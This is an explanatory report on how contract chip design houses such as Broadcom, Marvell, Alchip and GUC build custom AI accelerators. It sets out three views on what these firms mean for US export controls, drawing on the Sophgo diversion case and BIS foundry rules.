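# Custom chip design houses and export controls on AI accelerators

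## What a chip design house does and who the main ones are

A chip design house turns another company's plan for a chip into a design that a factory can manufacture, and often arranges the manufacturing too. Much of this work now goes into AI accelerators, chips that run the arithmetic of AI models quickly. The best-known accelerators are Nvidia's graphics processors (GPUs), and Nvidia sells the same chips to many buyers. Google, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI also commission custom accelerators, each designed for one company's workload. Engineers call such a custom chip an application-specific integrated circuit (ASIC).

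Few of these clients do all the design themselves. Most hire Broadcom or Marvell in the United States, or Alchip or Global Unichip (GUC) in Taiwan. The United States restricts exports of powerful accelerators, above all to China, and must enforce those restrictions on custom chips as well as GPUs. Design houses might make enforcement harder, because they help companies without a full chip team obtain an accelerator, or easier, because many clients' chips pass through a handful of firms. Which effect is stronger depends a good deal on what a design house does and what information it gets.

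### From specification to delivery

When a cloud company, for example, wants an accelerator for its own data centres, its architects start by writing a specification. It sets out which models the chip has to run and in what number formats, how much memory it needs, how fast its links to neighbouring chips must be, and how much power it may draw. At this stage the specification is the only document, and the client holds it.

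Logic design comes next. Engineers write register-transfer level (RTL) code, in a language such as Verilog, that specifies what every part of the chip does on each tick of its clock. Other engineers then simulate it for months, because a mistake found after the chip is made can mean paying for manufacture twice. Software converts the finished RTL into a netlist, a list of logic gates and the connections between them. Whoever writes the RTL normally owns it and guards it closely. A client that writes its own RTL can give the design house only the netlist, which contains everything the house must place and connect but is hard for engineers to read.

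An accelerator needs a serializer/deserializer (SerDes) to move data on and off the chip at high speed. This circuit packs many parallel signals into one fast stream and unpacks them at the other end. Most large accelerators also need an interface to high-bandwidth memory (HBM), the stacked memory that sits beside the processor. These circuits are partly analogue, and specialists have to rework them for each new manufacturing process, so most chip companies license them as finished blocks. The work is slow. GUC released an interface for HBM4, the newest generation of the memory, to a 3-nanometre production line in early 2025 and had proof that it worked in silicon about a year later, according to GUC's *2026 Annual Shareholders’ Meeting* (2026). A GUC circuit for linking two dies (separate pieces of silicon) inside one package took from November 2023 to the third quarter of 2025. The supplier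 still owns the licensed block when it is part of a client's chip, and often provides it as a finished layout whose internals the client never sees.

Physical design turns the netlist into a layout, the geometric shapes that make up the chip. Engineers rely heavily on software to position billions of transistors and route the wires between them through many layers of metal. They check that signals arrive on time and that every shape meets the rules of the foundry, the company that manufactures chips to other firms' designs. Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC) is the foundry for most advanced accelerators. Physical design is the core of a design house's work, and the house usually keeps the layout file on its own computers.

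Sending the final layout to the foundry is called tape-out, a name from the days of magnetic tape. The foundry now has the geometry too, and uses it to make masks, the stencils through which light prints each layer onto a silicon wafer. A mask set for an advanced process costs millions of dollars, so companies prepare carefully before taping out.

The wafers then spend months in the factory. Who orders them matters as much as who drew the layout. Under a turnkey contract, the design house buys the wafers in its own name, the foundry treats the house as its customer, and the client buys finished chips from the house. Until that sale goes through, the half-made chips are the house's inventory, so it can have large sums at risk. Marvell's *Form 10-K* (2026), its annual report to US regulators, says the company typically places firm orders with suppliers up to 26 weeks before it delivers to its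 customer, and may commit itself up to 52 weeks ahead to secure capacity. It occasionally orders before the customer has made a binding order. A client with enough staff can instead order wafers directly from the foundry and pay the house only for engineering.

A processor die needs memory, and packaging joins the two. In TSMC's method, CoWoS (chip on wafer on substrate), the processor and several stacks of HBM sit side by side on an interposer, a thin layer of fine wiring, which sits on a larger base called the substrate. TSMC does some of the packaging, and packaging and test contractors (OSATs) do the rest. Broadcom's *Form 10-K* (2025) lists its assembly and test suppliers as TSMC, Advanced Semiconductor Engineering, Foxconn, Amkor and Siliconware. Marvell uses subcontractors mainly in Taiwan, Canada, Korea, Singapore and China. Whoever does the packaging holds the physical chip, while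 the design house or the client keeps title to it.

Finally, the contractor tests the chips, usually with a programme that the design house's engineers wrote. Chips that pass go to the client or to the firm that builds the client's servers. Broadcom keeps most of its product inventory in a warehouse in Malaysia, so a chip for an American client may travel a long way to reach an American data centre. Title passes to the buyer at the sale.

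The company that buys a chip can be different from the one that specified it. Broadcom helps Google design and produce its tensor processing unit (TPU), and in December 2025 Broadcom's chief executive, Hock Tan, told analysts that the AI company Anthropic had ordered racks of Google's Ironwood TPU directly from Broadcom. The first order was for $10 billion and the second for $11 billion, according to Constellation Research's *Custom AI processors mean Broadcom printed money in Q4*. Amazon has also decided to start selling its own AI chips, and Chen (2026), in *Amazon 3Q26 earnings call*, connects this decision with TSMC's capacity. A design house knows the buyer when it sells the hardware itself, as Broadcom did with Anthropic, but may not know where a chip goes when a client resells it.

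### Three ways to divide the work

Contracts differ mainly in where the client's engineers stop and the house's engineers begin.

In the narrowest arrangement, the client designs the logic and the design house handles layout and production. GUC did this for Microsoft's second-generation Maia accelerator, according to *Geopolitical Tensions Fuel a Wave of AI Chip Independence* (2025), a survey of cloud companies' chip programmes by the Taiwanese market research firm TrendForce. The client keeps how the chip computes to itself, but the house still knows the chip's size, what it connects to and how many the foundry makes.

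In joint design, the client still decides what the chip is for and usually designs the parts that do the arithmetic, but the house joins in early, supplies the links and memory interfaces from its own library, and helps design the chip around them. The house therefore sees much more of the design than one that receives a netlist. TrendForce describes Meta's second MTIA accelerator as a joint development with Broadcom, and Amazon's Trainium 2 as one with Marvell. Tan describes Jalapeño, OpenAI's first custom accelerator, the same way.

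A client can also bring little more than a list of requirements. The house then proposes the architecture, writes or licenses the logic, lays it out and delivers tested parts. TSMC's *Global UniChip Corp*, a profile of GUC for TSMC's customers, lists this "spec-in" service along with processor integration, packaging, testing and supply-chain management. No large American cloud company is publicly known to buy its main accelerator this way, since they all employ chip architects. The service suits a company that has money and a workload but no chip team. Such a client complicates export control because it could not otherwise have built the chip.

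These arrangements overlap in practice. One house may offer all of them, and a client may take over more of the work with each generation of its chip.

### How a design house earns its money

A client pays a design house one-off fees to cover the cost of researching, designing and testing a new chip, called non-recurring engineering (NRE) fees (Taipei Times, 2026), and then pays for each chip the house delivers. Neither payment is certain. Marvell warns investors that customers may refuse to pay engineering fees, pay too little to cover the work, or fail to pay what they had agreed. Some projects never reach volume production, which leaves the house with only the engineering fees.

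The chips bring in most of the revenue. Turnkey production made up 74 percent of GUC's sales in December 2025, and engineering fees made up 25 percent. A month later, GUC (2026) reported 87 percent from turnkey and 13 percent from engineering and licensed blocks. The mix varies because fees come in large, irregular payments, while chips ship every month.

Production is the less profitable half of the business per dollar of sales. Under a turnkey contract, the house buys wafers, packaging and sometimes memory, and resells them inside the finished chip at a modest markup. As that business grew, GUC's gross margin fell from 32.4 percent in 2024 to 24.8 percent in 2025, even as revenue rose by 36 percent. The margin fell further, to about 21 percent, in the third quarter of 2026, when revenue was 118 percent higher than a year before, based on figures in Quartr's *Global Unichip Q3 2026 earnings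 summary* (2026).

Alchip had the opposite experience. Its revenue fell by 39 percent in 2025, but its net income fell by only 11 percent and its gross margin reached 42 percent in the last quarter, because engineering fees made up a larger share of revenue, according to Quartr's *Alchip Technologies (3661) Q4 2025 earnings summary* (2026). Broadcom's managers, by contrast, expected custom accelerators and more expensive memory to keep putting pressure on gross margin, according to Statementdog's transcript of the September 2026 earnings call, *博通 (AVGO) 2026 Q3 法說會逐字稿*.

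Those economics give a design house a strong reason to want the production contract as well as the design work. They also mean it usually knows how many chips are produced, because it pays for them.

Google and Amazon have thousands of engineers but still hire design houses, partly for the licensed blocks, which take years to develop and which Broadcom and Marvell have already built for their networking products. The uneven workload is another reason. A layout team for the most advanced processes is expensive and busiest in the months before tape-out, and a design house can move its people from one client to the next. TrendForce found that American cloud companies now release a new chip every one to two years. Generations therefore overlap, and a client may need two such teams at once.

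Access to supply may matter more than either, and a client that hires a design house is partly paying for that access. Broadcom, Marvell and MediaTek compete for wafers, advanced packaging, substrates and HBM as well as for design contracts, according to industry sources cited in *MediaTek, Marvell, Broadcom battle for ASIC supply through 2028* (Liu, 2026). Alchip's chairman, Johnny Shen, said in May 2026 that 3-nanometre chips were in even greater demand than memory and that a close partnership with TSMC was vital to serving his main customer.

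TrendForce says clients want custom chips so they can depend less on Nvidia and its rival AMD, have more control over cost and performance, and make their supply chains more flexible. In remarks that appear in CRN's *Broadcom Q3 Results*, Tan told analysts that Jalapeño runs advanced models at half the cost of a GPU and is comparable to Nvidia's Vera Rubin on OpenAI's workloads. Tan is selling the chip, and the comparison uses the workloads Jalapeño was designed for, so it shouldn't be read as a general ranking of chips. But his claims do explain why a company with a large and steady enough workload might accept the engineering cost.

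### Broadcom, Marvell, Alchip and GUC

Broadcom is a Delaware corporation headquartered in Palo Alto, California, and its shares trade on the Nasdaq. It had about 33,000 employees in November 2025, 57 percent of them in research and development, and it also runs a large software business. In September 2026 it expected to ship TPUs to Google and Anthropic, Jalapeño to OpenAI and MTIA chips to Meta during the following quarter, according to Constellation Research's *Broadcom reports strong Q3, sees AI chip revenue accelerating in Q4*. Shipments of custom accelerators had risen more than 3.5-fold in a year and brought in 73 percent of its AI revenue. Reuters' *Broadcom signs long-term deal to develop Google’s custom AI chips* (2026) reports that in April Broadcom disclosed a long-term agreement to develop and supply future TPUs, and a second one to supply networking and other parts for Google's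 racks until as late as 2031. It also reports that Anthropic is to draw on about 3.5 gigawatts of TPU capacity through Broadcom from 2027. Broadcom brings SerDes, processor cores, HBM integration and advanced packaging to these projects, and it sometimes supplies the whole rack, including its own network switches.

Marvell is also a Delaware corporation listed on Nasdaq, with headquarters in Wilmington and operations in China, India, Israel, Taiwan and several other countries. It took in $8.2 billion in the year to January 2026, about three quarters of it from data centres. Marvell told shareholders that custom silicon accounted for roughly 25 percent of that data-centre revenue, or about $1.5 billion. The Next Platform's *Custom Compute Engine Biz Growing More Than Marvell Ever Hoped* had modelled the company's results and reached a similar estimate of $1.47 billion for custom accelerators,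 rising past $3.3 billion two years later. Outsiders most often name Amazon and Microsoft as its clients. TrendForce linked Marvell to Trainium 2 and to an enhanced version of Microsoft's Maia in 2025. Marvell's contribution resembles Broadcom's and consists of very fast SerDes, die-to-die links, optical connections and custom HBM. It has completed several 5-nanometre designs and is working on 3-nanometre ones. Unusually for a chip design house, it also holds US government contracts, some of which restrict production abroad.

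Alchip is much smaller. Veterans of the chip industry in Silicon Valley and Japan founded it in 2003, and it is based in Taipei, according to TSMC's *Alchip Technologies*, although the parent company is registered in the Cayman Islands. In 2025 it had revenue of $992 million, with 78 percent coming from North America and 83 percent from high-performance computing and AI, according to Alchip Technologies. Alchip depends heavily on one customer, whose share of revenue fell from 60 percent in 2024 to 18 percent in 2025 after Alchip missed a generation of the customer's chip. Shen announced in May 2026 that the company had won the customer back and would start raising production of a 3-nanometre accelerator in June. He did not name the customer, but Taipei Times points to Amazon, which TrendForce had already linked with Alchip through Trainium 3. Amazon bought about $75 million of new Alchip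 shares that same month, a stake of less than 1 percent judging by Alchip's reported earnings per share. Alchip mainly sells physical design, packaging and production management. Its newest platform lets a client combine 2-nanometre computing dies with cheaper 3- or 5-nanometre dies that handle input and output, according to AI Magazine's *Alchip Reports ASIC-Leading 2nm Developments*.

GUC is a Taiwanese company with its head office in Hsinchu Science Park, near TSMC. TSMC is its largest shareholder, with 34.84 percent of its shares in March 2026, when TSMC's representatives also filled all four board seats not held by independent directors, including the chair. TSMC is also GUC's only foundry, so an official tracing a GUC chip to its manufacturer would be dealing with GUC's largest shareholder. In 2025, TrendForce identified one accelerator client, Microsoft. GUC tells shareholders that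 it helps customers develop AI accelerators with physical design and CoWoS packaging, but it doesn't name the customers. Its cloud-related revenue grew by 83 percent in 2025, but that category includes cryptocurrency chips as well as AI chips, so it is a poor measure of the accelerator business. GUC contributes HBM interfaces, die-to-die links and a good knowledge of TSMC's processes.

MediaTek, a Taiwanese designer of phone chips, has entered the business as Google's second TPU partner, alongside Broadcom. Qualcomm, its American rival in phone chips, is also a newcomer. Shen argues that clients will prefer Alchip to either company because Alchip sells no chips under its own brand.

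### Why a stage with few suppliers interests regulators

People who study export controls call a stage of the supply chain a chokepoint when it has so few suppliers that controlling them controls the product. This is more practical than watching every possible buyer of accelerators, because there are thousands of them and a blocked buyer can register a new company under another name. A design house is much harder to replace because it needs engineers who have taken large chips through an advanced process, circuit blocks that took a year or more to prove, and good standing with a foundry that has more orders than it can fill. A turnkey house also has the layout, wafer orders, test results and invoice, so an inspector could trace most of a chip's history through one company's files.

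The small number of design houses is not enough to justify watching them. A client with its own layout team can go straight to the foundry, leaving no design house with records of the work. The supplies that Liu's sources describe the houses fighting over come from other companies in the chain, chiefly TSMC and the memory makers, which may be tighter chokepoints. The case for watching design houses therefore depends on whether they have information the foundry lacks or can refuse something it cannot.

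US export controls cover both GPUs and custom chips above set performance levels. Sending such a chip to China or certain other destinations generally requires a licence from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency that writes and enforces these controls.

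## Three views of what design houses mean for export control

Hardly anyone has written about design houses as a separate export-control problem. Members of Congress write about foundries and Nvidia, researchers who want governments to track AI chips write about factories and memory, and the chip industry writes about lost sales. Their arguments imply three different views of design houses. The first is that the houses give officials many more firms to watch. The second is that they change little, because every accelerator still has to go through the same few factories. The third is that restricting design help would do the United States more harm than good. Nobody has set out any of these views in full, so this section assembles each from what its nearest supporters have written about related subjects.

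### More firms to watch

Proposals to govern AI through chips rely on the supply chain being narrow. Sastry and colleagues made the case in *Computing Power and the Governance of AI* (2024), and later writers have built on it. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) cites them for the point that AI chips come from fewer than 20 fabrication plants, so a government could track the supply by monitoring the plants. A draft treaty with commentary, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), adds that Nvidia designs the vast majority of AI chips. A regulator can therefore ask one company what most of the world's accelerators can do and who first bought them.

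Custom chips take away some of that convenience. Broadcom alone has Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta as customers for accelerators that Nvidia didn't design. *Alchip, GUC, and Faraday eye 2026 growth on US CSP chip orders* (Chen and Chen) lists Faraday, a third Taiwanese design house, among those that benefit as American cloud companies develop their own chips. Each project involves at least two companies that an official might need to question, the client and the design house. A client developing its first chip may have no experience with export controls.

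In *The Closing Window*, Barnett (2026), of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, thinks governments should protect the concentration of chip production while it lasts. Barnett says one way governments could lose the ability to restrain AI development is for production to spread until nobody can track it, which would be difficult to reverse. Barnett expects keeping production concentrated to be considerably easier for governments than tracing chips that companies have already sold.

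Barnett is referring to concentration in fabrication plants, high-bandwidth memory and the extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines that print a chip's finest layers. Barnett doesn't apply the argument to design firms, though doing so is reasonable up to a point. A regulator who could once have asked Nvidia now has to ask several companies, but there are still as few factories as before.

A design house also supplies engineering expertise, which a chip seller doesn't. Designing an advanced chip can take hundreds of specialised engineers several years, according to Reinsch and Junusova's *The Double-Edged Sword of Semiconductor Export Controls*, published in October 2025 by the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank. A Chinese company that can't buy the best GPUs could hire such a team from a design house, and its own staff might learn from the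 work. Engineers who have learned to take one chip through an advanced process can use that knowledge on the next, so the benefit can outlast GPUs, which go out of date.

John Moolenaar, the Michigan Republican who chairs the House Select Committee on China, has come closest to raising this worry. According to MeriTalk, he wrote to Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick on 28 January 2026 that Nvidia had given extensive technical support to the Chinese company behind the DeepSeek models. He said this support helped DeepSeek get high performance out of Nvidia's H800 chips by tuning algorithms, software and hardware together. His complaint is as much about the engineers' help as about the chips, but it concerns the use of a finished chip rather than the design of a new one, so it supports the case against design houses only by analogy. Still, a lawmaker who objects to Nvidia's engineers helping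 DeepSeek run its software would probably object more strongly to a Western team laying out a Chinese company's own accelerator.

A design house can also serve as a front for a barred buyer. In a letter to BIS on 6 August 2026, the House Select Committee on China (2026) said that Sophgo, a Chinese chip design company, ordered roughly $500 million of wafers from TSMC as if the chips were its own products, then diverted them to Huawei. The United States had barred Huawei from such chips since 2020. Huawei obtained millions of dies for its Ascend AI processors through Sophgo in 2023 and 2024, and the scheme came to light only in October 2024, when researchers at TechInsights found a TSMC die inside the processors. Reinsch and Junusova note that Sophgo denied the allegation. TSMC faces a possible penalty of $1 billion.

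A turnkey design house could make such a disguise easier to maintain, because the foundry may never deal with the client. The client may itself be a shell company, which someone can set up in days and run for years before the authorities close it. Reinsch and Junusova say that BIS, with few resources and outdated databases, struggles to keep up.

But the Sophgo affair is weak evidence against design houses, because in the committee's account Sophgo went straight to the foundry, without a design house such as Broadcom or Alchip in between. Moolenaar asked BIS to confirm that the Foundry Due Diligence Rule was still in force, not to police design houses. BIS had issued that rule in January 2025 to make foundries and packaging companies check the chips they handle. Its status had become unclear after BIS said it would not enforce a related rule, the AI Diffusion Rule.

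Concern about weak enforcement is bipartisan. In July 2026 Elizabeth Warren, the senior Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee, invoked a statutory power to demand information on what she called the administration's failure to enforce the controls on AI chips for China, according to the committee's *Warren Invokes Power Under Statute* (2026).

BIS has since moved some way towards watching designers themselves. In *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2026), the rule in force since 19 November, it explained that it wants oversight of companies from certain countries that use advanced factories in third countries. The rule leaves foundries and packagers fewer ways to clear a chip from such a designer. Whether a designer is covered depends on where it is or where its ultimate parent has its headquarters, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's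 *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). In South Korea, *美, 동남아 우회 AI칩 '패스트트랙' 닫았다…韓 파운드리·후공정 악영향 우려* (이, 2026) describes the target as Chinese companies that obtain advanced chips through shell companies abroad. To apply such a rule, somebody has to find out who designed a chip and who owns the designer, and each new client or design house adds to that work.

### The same few factories

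Some people would focus export controls on the factories, because a chip design is only a set of files until somebody manufactures it, and very few companies can. However many designers there are, they all depend on those few manufacturers. People who hold this view can accept everything Moolenaar says about Sophgo and still consider design houses a minor concern.

*How to Catch a GPU* (2026), a survey of ways to enforce an international agreement on AI, gives a detailed version of this argument. Only SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make high-bandwidth memory, TSMC fabricates almost all advanced logic, and only the Dutch company ASML makes EUV machines. Inspectors could therefore follow each chip from fabrication through testing and packaging to its installation in a controlled data centre without knowing who designed it, and officials could refuse transfers outside the system by default. The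 draft treaty mentions Nvidia's dominance, but its suggested list of things to monitor first includes memory production, logic dies, packaging, testing and server assembly, but not design.

Advanced packaging is even more concentrated. *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study of the industry's chokepoints, gives it a score of 8,100 on an index where a market with a single supplier scores 10,000. Chip design software scores 2,030.

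The foundry also works with the designer before any wafers are ordered. To lay out a chip for a particular process, engineers need the foundry's process design kit, a library of components and rules that the foundry updates about once a month. Reinsch and Junusova bring this up in a discussion of software piracy. At advanced processes, an outdated or stolen kit causes errors when engineers verify the design, and the foundry immediately becomes suspicious. Even with a competent design team, a secret client would need the foundry's cooperation, or a front good enough to obtain it, for months before tape-out.

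The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) reasons partly along these lines in its Foundry Due Diligence Rule, *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025). Since 2023, BIS had told foundries to be suspicious of any chip with more than 50 billion transistors and high-bandwidth memory. It concluded that this approach had failed because smaller chips could also exceed the performance limits, and because a customer could order a die just below the threshold and pay another company to package it into something more powerful.

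Designers might lie about a chip's performance, and a foundry could find it hard to catch them. Its contract might forbid it to examine the design file, and performance can be difficult to judge even with the file. BIS therefore turned to facts that are easier to check. The foundry knows which manufacturing process it used, and together the foundry and the packager can establish how many transistors the chip has. This spares officials from visiting every designer. China alone had 3,243 chip design companies in 2022, according to an industry association that Reinsch and Junusova cite.

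The same rule comes closest to official support for using design houses as gatekeepers. It lets foundries rely on certain designers' statements about a chip, and BIS keeps a list of approved designers. Officials noted that some designers and packagers have long complied with export controls. On this reasoning, it might be better if an unknown client came through an established house rather than approaching the foundry alone, because the house would see the specification and could turn down a project that made no commercial sense or a client that would not identify its owners.

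A design house would have good reason to do so, because it depends on its foundry's goodwill. The House Select Committee on China says that TSMC has cut ties with other firms over concerns like those about Sophgo. A design house that helped one client deceive its foundry would therefore risk its chip supply for every other client.

That last point is an inference from how the business works. BIS relies on listed designers for a chip's technical details, which is narrower than trusting them to investigate their clients. A design house might also prefer not to question a client with a large production order too closely.

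Huawei's experience is better evidence for watching the factories. In December 2025 the House Select Committee on China (2025), one of the sternest critics of the current controls, compared two of Huawei's processors. The 910C contained dies made by TSMC, while the 910D, which Huawei announced in July 2025, was to come from the Chinese foundry SMIC on a less advanced process. The committee considered the 910D a step backward, and credited the controls on chipmaking equipment and high-bandwidth memory with holding back SMIC and the memory maker CXMT. Huawei has its own chip design arm and didn't need a contract design house for either processor, but it lacked a factory.

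Relying so heavily on factories has two problems. First, a narrow supply chain offers no protection if no company in it checks carefully enough, as when TSMC made the dies in the Sophgo affair for more than a year. Second, the January 2025 rule was meant to fix this, but its checks have problems too. The Semiconductor Industry Association, the US industry's trade body, pointed out that the rule could require a packaging company to vouch for a finished chip before the foundry had sent it the wafer.

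The second difficulty is that advanced chipmaking may not stay concentrated in a few factories. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) warns that chip registries, export controls and supply-chain monitoring all depend on this concentration, which the people who design these measures cannot control. Barnett thinks a completely new way of making chips is unlikely soon, because manufacturing processes have historically taken decades to mature. But China's existing foundries would create the same problem if they caught up using known methods. If a restricted client could get an advanced chip made at home, the foreign design house might be the only company outside the country that knew about it.

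### What a restriction would cost

The case against restricting design help begins with the idea that Chinese companies respond to export controls. CSIS's *The Double-Edged Sword of Semiconductor Export Controls*, the first paper in the series to which Reinsch and Junusova contributed, describes two such responses. Companies can "design out" American technology by finding another supplier, or "design around" it by inventing something that makes it unnecessary.

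Reinsch and Junusova apply the idea to chip design. Reinsch ran US export administration as an under secretary of commerce in the Clinton administration. Companies with an interest in the subject, including the equipment maker Applied Materials, helped pay for the work, as did a trade group for design-software firms. Most of the paper is about electronic design automation (EDA), the software engineers use to design chips, and about licensed circuit blocks. It gives much less space to design services.

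Their argument starts with Synopsys, Cadence and Siemens EDA, which dominate design software worldwide, spend more than 30 percent of their revenue on research and have a large market in China. According to this argument, when the United States restricts sales, Chinese customers look for local tools, the Chinese government subsidises the companies that make them, and the American firms lose money they would have spent on staying ahead. The three firms' share of the Chinese market has fallen from about 90 percent several years ago, and the paper's estimates of it now range from 70 to 80 percent.

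In May 2025 the United States restricted sales of chip design software to China, and it lifted the restriction just over a month later, after trade talks in London. Reinsch and Junusova think this was especially damaging because Beijing learned that the supply could be cut off or restored depending on how negotiations were going. Customers who expect another interruption have a reason to switch suppliers even while sales are legal.

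This argument can be extended to design houses. If a Western or Taiwanese house has to refuse a Chinese client, the client takes its specification to a Chinese supplier such as VeriSilicon, which licenses circuit blocks and designs custom chips. That supplier gets the money and experience instead, and American officials can no longer ask a company within their reach about the project.

That loss of information may be the best reason to leave design help unrestricted, though Reinsch and Junusova write about revenue and substitution instead. They do observe that many Taiwanese chip firms keep a low profile in their dealings with China, and that Taiwanese chip designers worry more about scrutiny from Washington than about losing Chinese clients. This supports the argument, because firms that are afraid of attention are unlikely to volunteer what they know. On the other hand, what a design house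 knows about a project is of no use to BIS unless the house reports it or BIS asks.

The Semiconductor Industry Association (2025) made the broader commercial case in comments to BIS on 14 March 2025. It represents more than 99 percent of the American chip industry by revenue and nearly two thirds of non-American chip firms. The association accepts that export controls are necessary for national security, but argues that recent ones have led customers around the world to shift to non-American suppliers and have provoked retaliation. About 70 percent of the industry's revenue comes from overseas, and it spends around a fifth of revenue on research, so losing foreign customers also reduces research at home. The association asked the Commerce Department to find out whether competitors outside US jurisdiction were replacing American technology, and to coordinate controls with other supplier countries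 so that its members weren't the only ones bound by them.

None of this was about contract design houses. The association mostly asked BIS for exemptions, such as one for chips with fewer than ten billion transistors and another for the shared wafers on which several customers make prototypes. It didn't ask BIS to abandon its checks on foundries. One request illustrates the substitution argument on a small scale. The association wanted approval of an American packaging company to cover its wholly owned subsidiaries abroad. Otherwise, it predicted, foreign packagers would "simply backfill" the lost business, with no benefit to national security.

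Companies in allied countries bear costs too. 이 reported fears that the November 2026 rule would hurt Samsung's foundry and South Korean packaging firms, which had used a quicker route for orders from chip designers in third countries.

The claim that strict controls can backfire has some theoretical support. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* summarises a game-theoretic model of export controls by Yoon and colleagues, in which very strict controls speed up the rival's own innovation and very lenient ones allow persistent evasion. The best results in the model come from well-targeted enforcement at a cost that regulated firms can bear. Such a model can show that backfiring is possible, but not whether a BIS limit on design help would be strict enough to cause it.

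Reinsch and Junusova conclude, more cautiously than their paper's title suggests, that in chip design, shortages of engineers and poor enforcement are more prevalent threats to American economic security than Chinese companies' efforts to design out American products. They report that experts think China is unlikely to produce leading design software for at least another decade. If so, a Chinese client that loses Western help could struggle for years, which is the purpose of a restriction.

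Other CSIS researchers disagree about cause and effect. CSIS's *Designing Out U.S. Technology* describes an emerging consensus that the controls held China back in the short term, with less certain long-term effects. *The True Impact of Allied Export Controls*, also from CSIS, covers chipmaking equipment and argues that Beijing was trying to replace foreign suppliers long before the controls. For instance, a state fund invested in the equipment maker AMEC in 2015, and China later made its greatest progress in sectors without export controls. If Chinese companies are going to replace their Western suppliers anyway, a restriction only makes those suppliers lose the revenue sooner. The evidence on equipment may not apply to design services, where a supplier needs engineers and licensed blocks rather than a factory full of machines.

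The revenue argument is also stronger for American design houses such as Broadcom and Marvell than for Taiwan's Alchip. If a rule made Alchip lose a Chinese client, the direct loss would fall mainly on Taiwan. The US government might care less about that loss, but it would need Taiwan's cooperation to enforce the rule.

### Where the views part

Much of the disagreement is about which companies to count. A handful of design houses would hardly strain an agency that already deals with Nvidia and TSMC, but the design houses have a larger number of clients, and even more companies might own or stand behind those clients. People who think officials must know each designer and its parent company urgently need these counts, but people who trust the foundries to check every chip don't need them.

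US law may not cover everything a design house does. A finished accelerator is a physical object, and US rules can apply to it even abroad. Advice from a Taiwanese engineer to a Chinese client is harder to regulate, especially if the chip stays within the performance limits. If the law doesn't cover such help, Washington would have to write a new rule to restrict it, and the industry's warnings about cost are about that rule.

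Those who would monitor factories and those who distrust intermediaries disagree about verification. The foundry, the packager and the design house each know part of a chip's history, but none of them necessarily knows who will use the chip a year later. Relying on design houses as gatekeepers makes sense only if they know something about the buyer that the foundry doesn't, and will act on it.

People also disagree about what it means to obey a limit. Nvidia made the A800 and H800 for Chinese customers to comply with the 2022 export rules. Gina Raimondo, then Commerce Secretary, criticised the company for trying to get around them, and BIS changed the limits in October 2023 to cover both chips. The same question has come up over custom chips for ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok. A design house that keeps a client's chip just under the threshold could be complying with the rule, or helping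 the client defeat the rule's purpose. People in the industry tend to take the first view, and China hawks in Congress the second.

Finally, a restriction on design help achieves little if Chinese clients can get comparable help at home. The client still gets its chip, while Western and Taiwanese design houses lose their fees and officials lose sight of the project. If Chinese design houses are well behind, the same restriction could delay a client by years or force it to settle for a worse accelerator. In both cases, the client also needs a foundry to make the chip.

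## How many firms a regulator would have to watch

Google and Amazon accounted for nearly all the custom accelerators shipped for servers in 2024, with 64 percent and 36 percent respectively, according to Counterpoint Research's *AI Server Compute ASIC Shipments to Triple by 2027* (2026). In that January 2026 report, Counterpoint forecasts that Meta and Microsoft will add large volumes by 2027, and lists OpenAI, ByteDance and Apple among the other companies deploying such chips. The number of firms a regulator has to watch may grow much more slowly than the number of chip owners, because several owners can share a designer and nearly all of them share a factory.

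### Which design house works for which client

Google's chips are the hardest to match with a designer. In April 2026 Google announced two eighth-generation TPUs, the 8t for training AI models and the 8i for running them. Broadcom was Google's only TPU partner from 2015 until MediaTek joined, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google splits its TPU into two chips for the first time*.

Reports conflict on which design house got which Google chip. Counterpoint Research and The Next Web's *Google is building a four-partner chip supply chain to challenge Nvidia* both attributed the training chip to Broadcom and the inference chip (for running a trained model) to MediaTek. But on a September earnings call transcribed by Statementdog, Broadcom's Hock Tan said his company was already shipping the inference chip, the 8i, ahead of MediaTek's training chip, the 8t. The table below follows Tan because he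 presumably knows what Broadcom ships. Either Google changed its plan or specialist analysts had the two chips reversed, and an official who relied on their reports could have questioned the wrong company.

MediaTek has also won a large share of orders for the ninth-generation TPU, according to a Commercial Times story cited in TrendForce's *MediaTek Advances 400G SerDes on 2nm* (2026). The rows for Amazon and Microsoft rely on TrendForce's May 2025 survey, so Microsoft's arrangements in particular may have changed.

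| Client | Accelerator | Design house | Foundry | Stage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google | TPU v7 (Ironwood) | Broadcom | TSMC (inferred) | Shipping in volume to Google and Anthropic |
| Google | TPU 8i | Broadcom | TSMC | In production since mid-2026 |
| Google | TPU 8t | MediaTek, with Google | TSMC | Production due to start in late 2026 |
| Google | TPU v9 | MediaTek, for a major share | TSMC (inferred) | Mass production expected in early 2028 |
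| Amazon | Trainium 2 | Marvell | TSMC (inferred) | In use |
| Amazon | Trainium 3 | Alchip | TSMC (inferred) | Production rising in 2026 |
| Microsoft | Maia 2 | GUC, with Marvell on an enhanced version | TSMC | In development in May 2025 |
| Meta | MTIA, three generations | Broadcom | TSMC (inferred) | Deliveries planned to the end of 2027 |
| OpenAI | Jalapeño | Broadcom | TSMC (inferred) | Shipping, with a successor close to tape-out |
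| Two unnamed clients | Not public | Broadcom | TSMC (inferred) | Not public |

Tom's Hardware names TSMC as the foundry for both eighth-generation TPUs, and GUC uses only TSMC. The inferred entries are based on Counterpoint Research's estimate that TSMC makes close to 99 percent of the wafers for the ten largest clients' custom accelerators. The last row is included because Broadcom told analysts it had six customers for custom accelerators but named only Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta. Anthropic doesn't have its own row because it buys a chip that Google commissioned.

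The table has no column for packagers because companies rarely say who packaged each chip. Counterpoint Research finds that TSMC also gets most of the packaging work. The rest goes to contractors such as those named in Broadcom's annual report. Two of those, Advanced Semiconductor Engineering and Siliconware, have the same parent company.

Google, Amazon and Microsoft have each used more than one design house. Amazon moved from Marvell to Alchip between generations of Trainium, and Microsoft hired Marvell while GUC was still working on Maia 2.

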